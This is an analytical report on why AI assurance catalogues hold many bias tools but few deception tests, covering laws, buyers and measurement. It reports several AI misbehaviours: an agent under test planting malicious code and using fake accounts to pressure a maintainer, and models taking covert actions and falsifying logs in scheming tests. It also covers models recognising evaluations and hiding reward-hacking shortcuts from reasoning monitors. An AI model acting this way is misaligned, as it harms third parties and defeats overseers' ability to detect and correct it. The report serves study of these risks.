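The OECD has a page on scheming in its incident monitor, a separate database built from news reports. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* covers experiments from September 2025 in which models hid their aims and adapted to avoid detection. The monitor classes the research as an "AI hazard" because it points to plausible future harm and no actual harm had occurred.

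An AI system wrote the summary and assigned the classification, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. The system also classified articles about the same research inconsistently, with TIME's labelled as being about a hazard, ZDNet's as background information and MediaNama's as being about an incident that had already caused harm.

The labels are much like the catalogue's: safety, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness and digital security, and "democracy and human autonomy". Unlike the catalogue, the page uses the words "deception" and "scheming", so a keyword search can find it. The page lists news articles but offers no tool for checking a model.

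The monitor therefore weakens one possible explanation for the gap, that deception had never reached the OECD's databases. It doesn't show that the people who run the catalogue have considered deception, because software logged the entries.

### What the institute learned from an incident

The clearest example of what a government body can learn with privileged access is an accidental discovery by UK AISI. According to its *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the AI agents being tested had begun acting against real people and organisations.

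The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

In one case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

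This was autonomy risk as defined here, and the fake accounts were also deception. But the institute had set out to measure capability, and it learned of this behaviour through a security alarm. A catalogue would have listed the test under cybersecurity.

The institute then treated the incident as a question about alignment as well as security. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by staying within the limits it has been given. This definition is broader than Apollo's, which is based on goals.

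In the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model through it again. They studied what the model did, read its written reasoning and asked it which actions were within the task's scope.

The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

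Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building a simulated network, but a questionnaire would have been misleading here because the model could give the right answer about harm and then act against it. This is a reason to be cautious about any deception test that scores only written answers, including some in the public collection.

The finding also affects which runs a tester should count. Suppose the accounts agent writes "this company is probably imaginary" and then hides the £900 payment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, though a tester might discard the run because the agent didn't believe anyone would be hurt. In the real incident, the model had the same kind of belief and it was false.

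UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but these models also remarked more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate may therefore reflect evaluation awareness rather than a real improvement.

A published simulation would let outsiders repeat part of this work on released models. The original conditions would be harder to reproduce, because developers don't normally offer customers a model with its hacking safeguards switched off.

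### What METR could not rule out

If deception tests were only missing from the public catalogues, the organisations that hold the best ones should be able to give confident answers about their own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed one attempt to do so.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. One of its central claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe kind of misalignment that is present in all situations and that the company hasn't discovered. It supports this with four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment of those models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

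Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't fail for the same reason. If a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, the alignment assessment becomes less reliable. Some of the experience with earlier models also becomes less reliable, because it rests partly on similar assessments. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

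In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

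Why they agree matters, because capability limits tend to disappear. If next year's model can do more, the same evidence about its propensities will support a weaker conclusion.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, so it covers the written case, not everything Anthropic might have known. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

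Others agree that the methods are immature. UK AISI's November 2025 post *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for signs of misalignment "still nascent". Ten months later, Cotra saw no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

A better catalogue would close only part of the gap. If the OECD added all six scheming tests with good labels, a company could find and run them, but it still couldn't rule out deception from a clean result. According to METR, a leading developer with far more information was in much the same position.

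### Who decides what outsiders can test

The other constraint is access to unreleased models, internal logs and computing power, none of which can go into a catalogue. CSIS points out that most of the leading research on misalignment takes place inside AI companies or in partnership with them because they have these resources.

The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it depends on developers' goodwill and that changing this would require legislation. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days.

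If a company planned to release a model in three weeks, losing seventeen days would have left the institute only four days to test it. The episode also shows that a company's goodwill may not be enough when its own government objects.

Non-profit evaluators depend on similar arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside their own companies. These risks arise before a model is released, or without any release, so a test that works only on public models would come too late.

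On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by 春夏冬 (2026), reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the group's risk analysis.

The first results came out on 5 November and covered a different subject, the use of AI to speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

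METR had greater access, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information from what the public saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already going too fast, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

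## How laws, buyers and research communities shape supply

Developers and government institutes keep much of their work on deception private, while companies now sell and advertise bias audits. This may be because people build and list tools mainly where somebody has to pay for them or wants to.

### From a city law to a catalogue entry

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good case for studying how laws shape the supply of tools, because most of the steps between the law and the catalogues are publicly documented. The city council passed it in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country.

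New York City's AI hiring law covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, and compares the rates as the four-fifths rule does. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a bad result has to publish it but can keep using the software.

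Employers therefore needed auditors. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or around this new business. They explain that the law relied on a market for audits, rather than strict limits on the software, to spread good practice. Some firms prepared clients for an audit, while others did the audit, advised on fixing problems or certified that someone else's audit had been done properly. Two interviewees said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than help with an audit alone.

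Companies that make hiring software have no duties under the law, but their customers do, so some makers commissioned audits anyway.

Companies then turned audits into products. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company, Eticas, built to automate compliance. Holistic AI sells an audit platform "created as a solution" to the law. The UK portfolio published a case study of the platform on 19 September 2023, eleven weeks after the law took effect. According to the case study itself, the example doesn't directly relate to British regulatory principles. Holistic AI also got its New York audits into the OECD catalogue.

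Employers without enough past data may use test data for the audit, and even this exception led to a listing. The OECD's *FairNow* use case describes a company that writes artificial CVs for this purpose. The CVs are identical except for details that suggest a race or gender, so any difference in scores must come from those details. The OECD published the use case together with the UK portfolio, and separately lists FairNow's general compliance platform.

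### How much auditing the law produced

The law seems to have produced listings more easily than audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits for over a year and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove a company broke the law.

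Two of the three busiest auditors, Holistic AI (20% of the reports) and BABL AI (16%), have case studies in the UK portfolio. BABL AI admits in its case study that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores, so they couldn't show how the software treats people. An employer that only wants to meet its legal duty has little reason to pay for a better audit.

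Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper reports that New York City's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively.

The prospect of customers was probably enough to attract vendors, even if many of the customers never came, so the number of entries shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much auditing takes place. This also makes the law's influence more impressive, because a weakly enforced rule in one city led to entries in a British and an international catalogue.

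A tool built for one law may be unsuitable elsewhere. The OECD catalogue's entry *Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* covers a report that found recruitment audit tools were often inadequate for complying with UK equality law.

### Duties that call for checklists

Data protection law creates demand for a different type of tool. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. For example, a hospital that wants AI to sort patients' messages by urgency would probably need one. The hospital would describe how it plans to use the messages, judge whether that use is necessary, identify the risks to patients and explain how it will reduce them.

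The hospital's own staff can do this, so they are more likely to want a template or a training course than an outside auditor. This may partly explain why Papademas and colleagues found privacy among the three leading objectives for procedural and educational tools but not for technical ones. The privacy rule requires a judgement, which a good checklist helps staff make, whereas software can calculate the ratios that New York's law requires.

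### Tools for duties that haven't started

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Vendors are already building tools for the Act. The catalogue's newest entries include a dataset that matches the Act's obligations to the evidence a company would need. An older OECD entry describes a platform that sorts a company's AI systems by the EU's risk levels and displays them in red, amber and green. In June 2026 the OECD added a handbook that explains the Act to border guards, police and immigration officials. Companies that sell in Europe expect a large cost and want to prepare for it.

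The catalogue includes at least one product specifically for South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The product is xsoft comply, the record-keeping software from the autumn sample.

### Who buys AI assurance in Britain

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024), a UK government report, estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employ 12,572 people and add £1.01 billion a year to the economy. The report draws on an economic analysis, a survey of 1,347 business leaders, interviews and focus groups.

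Only 84 of these firms specialise in assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main businesses and 33 companies that mainly use AI themselves. Specialised firms sell mostly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, which are used to dealing with regulators and auditors.

Most customers for AI assurance want to protect their reputation. DSIT also cites a study by British regulators suggesting that more of them are considering the EU AI Act and New York's bias law when they buy assurance. This would explain why a vendor might list a product for the New York law in a British catalogue.

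In the survey, 98% of business leaders had heard of risk assessment and 94% of performance testing, but only 62% had heard of bias audits. Red teaming, the closest of these techniques to a deception test, was known to 35%. Anyone selling a deception test to ordinary British companies would first have to explain what it was for.

DSIT found that buyers often don't understand the risks of AI or the rules that apply to them. Nobody has set up a system for checking whether assurance tools work. Independent suppliers also struggle to get access to the models they are supposed to assess. DSIT thinks this may help explain why developers are the biggest suppliers, since they already know how their models were built.

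The government's roadmap of September 2025 found similar obstacles. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists them as quality, a shortage of skilled people, access to information and the speed at which AI changes. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* adds that the national accreditation service doesn't yet accredit any existing AI assurance certifications.

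The UK government nevertheless predicts in the roadmap that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI disappear. A year earlier, DSIT had forecast £6.53 billion based on recent growth. The gap between them suggests neither forecast is very reliable.

To help the market grow, the UK government promised a skills framework, an innovation fund and a consortium to work towards an assurance profession. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported the consortium's launch in June. The fund prioritises the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy rather than types of danger, though a project on deception could still apply.

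### The few buyers of tests for loss of control

Any company with many job applicants might buy a bias audit, but the obvious buyers of a test for loss of control are the few companies that develop the most capable models (a "handful", according to DSIT). Government institutes also want such tests, but the UK AI Security Institute writes many of its own and gives its software away.

Suppose a test costs £300,000 to develop. To cover that, 1,000 employers would each have to pay £300, or six AI developers would each have to pay £50,000. The developers can easily afford this, so price isn't the main obstacle. But a seller with six possible customers can easily contact them all directly, so it has much less use for a catalogue entry than a seller with 1,000. The developers can also build the test themselves, and many would prefer to, because outsiders would need access to unreleased models.

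The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A bad grade may embarrass a company, but it can improve the grade without buying anything.

Defence could become another source of demand. Imperial College London researchers found that defence and security bodies want AI assurance because mistakes can have severe consequences and because they need to check suppliers' claims. But confusion about what is on offer, slow procurement and obstacles to sharing information hold them back. Any tools they do commission may also be secret and so never appear in a public catalogue.

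The market for tests of autonomy risk could grow as ordinary companies start to use AI agents. For example, a retailer that lets an agent issue refunds has a reason to check whether the agent stays within its limits. The agent security tools in the newest catalogue entries may be an early sign of this growth.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Laws have begun to impose duties related to loss of control. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. The Act presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*).

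The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply and find another way to show that it does. Loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess.

The code also requires them to bring in independent external evaluators. It exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and developers that search but can't find anyone qualified. The second exemption suggests the drafters expected a shortage of evaluators.

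Hacker and colleagues object that the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although ordinary models can also discriminate on a large scale. In practice, the Act deals with bias mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, which affect a great many companies, and with loss of control through its rules for a few large developers. Even if the EU enforced both sets of rules equally well, the rules for high-risk systems would create far more customers for tools.

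The code has already influenced researchers. Prandi and colleagues took their list of capabilities and propensities from it, and Emmerson and colleagues built their dashboard around its four risks. So a rule can lead to new tools even when those tools have few buyers, though research teams built these rather than vendors looking for customers.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. The payments news site The Paypers summarises the laws' main requirements in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit duty in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

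| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Yes, from 2028 |

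SB 53 comes closest to covering the alignment problems that the catalogues lack tools for. The incidents it requires developers to report include a model using deception to get around their controls or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The law therefore gives developers a reason to monitor models in use, but it doesn't require them to buy a deception test.

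There is little sign that these laws have produced catalogue entries yet. Of 20 entries that the OECD uploaded between June and August 2026, two mention the EU AI Act in their summaries and none mentions a state law on frontier AI. Voluntary promises can also lead to a listing. One of the 20 entries, on Amazon Nova Premier, came closest to addressing loss of control in the earlier search. The OECD's description of the evaluation refers to Amazon's own safety framework and not to any law. Amazon cites the same evaluation in its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme that began with the G7.

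It may be too early for audit products to have appeared in response to Illinois's law. New York City passed its hiring law in 2021, and the British case study appeared shortly after that law took effect in 2023. If Illinois follows the same course, audit products should start to appear around 2028. They may not be tests of models, however, because an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its published framework needs documents and interviews, and might submit a checklist to a catalogue instead.

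### Where the explanation falls short

New York's law can't explain why fairness was already prominent before it. The OECD's illustrative 2021 sample of technical tools included more for fairness than for any other purpose, and companies such as IBM had published free fairness software years before any city required an audit.

Transparency and robustness are also hard to explain by a single law. Many laws partly mandate transparency, including New York's requirements for notices and published summaries, but none explains why it came first in the OECD catalogue. Companies have an obvious reason to buy robustness tools even without a law, because they lose money when their systems break or criminals get in. This is only weak evidence that tools appear where somebody *wants* to pay, since for almost any tool one can nearly always find someone who wanted it after the fact.

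Sustainability is a more useful test because its result was not guaranteed. The OECD's principles mention sustainable development, the catalogue has a label for environmental sustainability, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use. Papademas and colleagues still found very few sustainability tools. Three of the OECD's summer 2026 entries had some environmental purpose, but only one, the AI Energy Score, rates the energy efficiency of AI models. The other two use AI to save water and to fight climate change.

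A principle and a label aren't enough to produce many tools. The energy rule, like the duties on loss of control, applies to a small number of developers, and most companies don't have to prove how much electricity their AI uses. This supports the explanation based on buyers and suggests that adding a "deception" label to the catalogue would make existing tests easier to find but wouldn't by itself lead anyone to build more.

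The explanation is weakest for free software. Most of the catalogue's technical tools are popular GitHub projects, many of which have no paying customers. Their supply depends more on what researchers and programmers choose to work on.

### Two research communities

AI ethics researchers tend to study harms such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers tend to study deception and loss of control. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one of the two fields, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields.

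The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the relative sizes of the fields. If people chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would cross between fields of equal size, but only 18% would cross if one field had 90% of the researchers. The concentration of links in so few papers is better evidence of a divide, because it means contact between the fields depends on a small number of people.

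The ethics community was closer to the bodies that built the catalogues. The British portfolio came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *From roadmap to reality* (2022) mentions both the portfolio and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant programme for new ways to address bias and discrimination. The same unit therefore listed tools and helped to fund more of them for one type of risk. The government gave work on the most advanced models to a different body, now the AI Security Institute, which opened five months after the portfolio.

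The evidence from the OECD is more indirect. Executives from Microsoft and IBM helped lead the working group, and researchers at both companies built fairness software. The principles the OECD chose in 2019 also reflected the concerns of that time, when few systems could plausibly have deceived their testers.

This influence began before there were any buyers. Groves and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 public comments on the final draft of New York's rules came from civil society organisations, some of which included members of their research team. Only four came from audit firms. Researchers had already shown that software could discriminate, and civil rights advocates had used such findings to argue for a law before the vendors arrived. The law and the research community are thus not fully separate explanations, because the research community helped to produce the law.

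The safety community has since developed closer ties to the catalogues. In 2024, DSIT said that its assurance unit would work with the institute on new techniques, and the institute was a partner in the OECD's 2026 call for open-source tools. But the institute's collection of scheming tests has no entry of its own, although submitting one only requires filling in a form. A shortage of buyers can't explain this, because the institute is publicly funded and doesn't need customers.

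## Why a bias test is easier to package than a deception test

A second possible cause of the pattern is that some problems are easy to turn into software that a stranger can download and use, while others are hard to package this way even when someone is willing to pay for it.

### A bias test that needs three things

Demographic parity requires a system to give a favourable result to the same share of each group. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of men and 45% of women, so it missed parity by 0.15. Suppose those rates came from approving 600 of 1,000 men and 225 of 500 women.

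A program can calculate the demographic parity difference from just a table of applicants with one column for the group and one for the outcome. The same few lines of code work whether a neural network or a bank clerk made the decisions, and they work for job applications or university places too. The calculation also needs little data. If the lender had the same approval rates but only 200 male and 200 female applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 samples.

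The number doesn't account for whether the applicants could repay. The difference would still be 0.15 even if the lender predicted perfectly, so that the 600 men and 225 women it approved were exactly the applicants who would repay. The lender could close the gap by lending to 75 more women, all of whom would default. A quarter of the women with loans would then default and none of the men, which fails a measure that compares repayment among approved applicants. It could instead refuse 150 men who would have repaid. It would then approve 75% of creditworthy men and 100% of creditworthy women, which fails a measure called equal opportunity.

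Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for imperfect predictions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If two groups repay at different rates, no score can meet three common standards of fairness at once, except in special cases.

Which measure the lender should use depends partly on why the women in this example repay less often. If the lender charged them higher interest, it helped cause the difference, which strengthens the case for equal approval rates. The table can't show the reason. It also can't show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, so equal opportunity is hard to calculate from real records, while demographic parity needs only the lender's decisions. Even among fairness measures, the one that is easiest to package therefore has an advantage unrelated to whether it is right. Taking such a number too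 seriously can lead to faulty fixes like those Kaye and Dixon found in fairness software.

### A test for covert rule-breaking

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so they measured "covert actions", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information".

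The researchers never told the models to act covertly, but put them in situations where doing so would help them reach a goal. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes some of these situations. In one, an agent gets an impossible software task, and the testers check whether it claims to have finished. In another, it has to record readings that exceed a limit and can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log.

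The researchers also tried to reduce the behaviour by training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations and covered more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2% on a separate set of conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI used a different method for these conversations, so the two results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

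| | Demographic parity difference | Test for covert actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Several rival measures, each with a formula | A working definition that depends on judging what was "deliberate" |
| Data needed | Existing records of decisions | Invented situations, and transcripts of what the model did in them |
| Access to the system | None, if the records exist | The running model, preferably with its private reasoning |
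| How rare the behaviour is | A gap of 15 points is visible in a few hundred decisions | Fewer than 1 run in 200 for the retrained models |
| Can the system react to the test? | A loan model can't | A language model may recognise the test and behave differently |

Each competing definition of fairness has a formula, so a toolkit can include all of them and let the user choose, even though the definition of fairness is no more settled than that of deception. A deception test has to establish that the act was deliberate, and there is no formula for that. If the accounts agent from the earlier example leaves a £900 payment out of its report, the payment log proves the omission, but the agent might have been hiding the payment or just writing a short report.

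One way to tell the difference is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for this study. People who download the test scenarios don't get that access.

The reasoning can also be hard to read. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), it can run to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and used "Redwood", the name of a research group, for almost anything to do with AI safety. They needed extensive manual review to work out these meanings, and a program that searched for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed many of the references.

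### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose an agent hides an unauthorised payment once in every 1,000 runs. If companies use the agent for a million tasks a week, this happens about 1,000 times a week. How many test runs would someone need to notice it?

The chance that a single run looks clean is 0.999, so the chance that *n* independent runs all look clean is 0.999^*n*.

| Runs | Chance of seeing nothing |
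|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,995 | 5% |

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. InstrumentalEval, one of the public scheming tests, has 76 prompts. A tester who ran each prompt once would have about a 93% chance of missing a behaviour this rare and recording a falsely reassuring score of zero.

Software can repeat a test 3,000 times overnight, so the number of runs alone doesn't make packaging impossible. Checking the output is harder. If a second model grades the transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it will produce about 30 false alarms alongside three real cases, and someone has to read all 33. A tester would need far more runs, roughly 47,000 of each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deception rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

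The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating the £900 bill test three thousand times mostly shows how the agent handles that bill. The agent might behave well every time and still misreport a failed delivery.

### When the model recognises the test

A low score from a well-designed test with plenty of runs can still mislead if the model detects that it's being tested. After the training against scheming, o4-mini mentioned being evaluated in 5.5% of samples, up from 0.9%, and o3 in 4.5%, up from 2.3%. Apollo and OpenAI then edited o3's reasoning to see whether this affected its behavior. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being evaluated and less common when they inserted it. So part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may have come from the model getting better at detecting tests.

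OpenAI points out that training against scheming can either stop a model from scheming or teach it to hide its scheming better, and that these outcomes look the same from outside. Developers normally fix a fault by training until the bad output disappears, but with scheming, that doesn't show the fault is fixed.

Ordinary training can also raise a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. In an experimental run meant only to improve abilities, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's follow-up of March 2026 looked at the wider habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, which they call metagaming. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late stage of that training and o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could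 not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

They also found metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies from real use. At that rate, a tester would need about 10,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

Careful writing can't always make a test realistic. Souly and colleagues point out that many of the behaviours they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks, which developers probably don't yet give to models. Such a task is therefore good evidence to a model that it is being tested.

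Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the result for o3, but also newer work by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to the reasoning of models with public weights and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have the first without the second. When a model recognises a test, a clean result is harder to trust, but a tester can't dismiss it by assuming that the model was faking.

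*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one advanced model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A packaged tool can also measure evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that works with any test written for Inspect. The software shows a model a transcript and asks, in several ways, whether the conversation came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each closed-model company's models, the newest scored highest.

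This tool shows that something in this area can be packaged. But it measures only a capability, whether a model can spot a test when asked, and leaves out whether the model thinks about tests unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. It also relies on the model answering honestly. Unlike the formula for demographic parity, which is the same for every lender, the questions need adjusting for each model, because a set that works on one can work much less well on another.

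Some bias tests share this problem, since a chatbot may recognise a stock question about stereotypes as a test just as easily as it would a scheming scenario. Bias tests have the greatest advantage when they audit past decisions, because the system can no longer change what it did in response to the test.

News of better-behaved models is therefore hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may be becoming aligned, or they may be getting better at doing whatever they believe the grader rewards. Apollo examined this question in a July 2026 paper and found that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) increased reward-seeking. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends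 on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability. A small change in how a packaged test describes its grader could therefore change the score.

### Google's accidental penalty

An accident at Google shows how a simple measure can improve while the behaviour gets worse. In a small training run, Google used a penalty to stop a model from taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by editing a test so that broken code passes. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

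During training, the model's open discussion of such shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and Google didn't use it for any product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

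A tool that counts suspicious phrases in a model's reasoning would be easy to package, but in this case it would have reported a 61% improvement. It might still work on a model that nobody had penalised for its reasoning, but an outside user usually can't find out whether a model has been penalised this way.

### Objections to the research on scheming

Some researchers think the tests are weaker than this account suggests, for a different reason. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The early results were exciting, but Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to talk to a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

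Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory is unclear, and that researchers describe the results in exaggerated terms. They cite the TaskRabbit episode as one such anecdote. A researcher, not GPT-4, suggested using TaskRabbit, and the researcher had to browse the web for the model. Without the full transcript, it's hard to tell how much help the model had in deciding to lie.

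They give an example of a missing control. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, then mentions that another is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would be alarmed. But if the instructions are to finish some sums and to allow a shutdown, people treat the same wavering as evidence that AI resists being switched off. They also object to the blackmail scenario, now in the institute's own collection of tests, because its designers closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. That shows the model *can* produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often it would.

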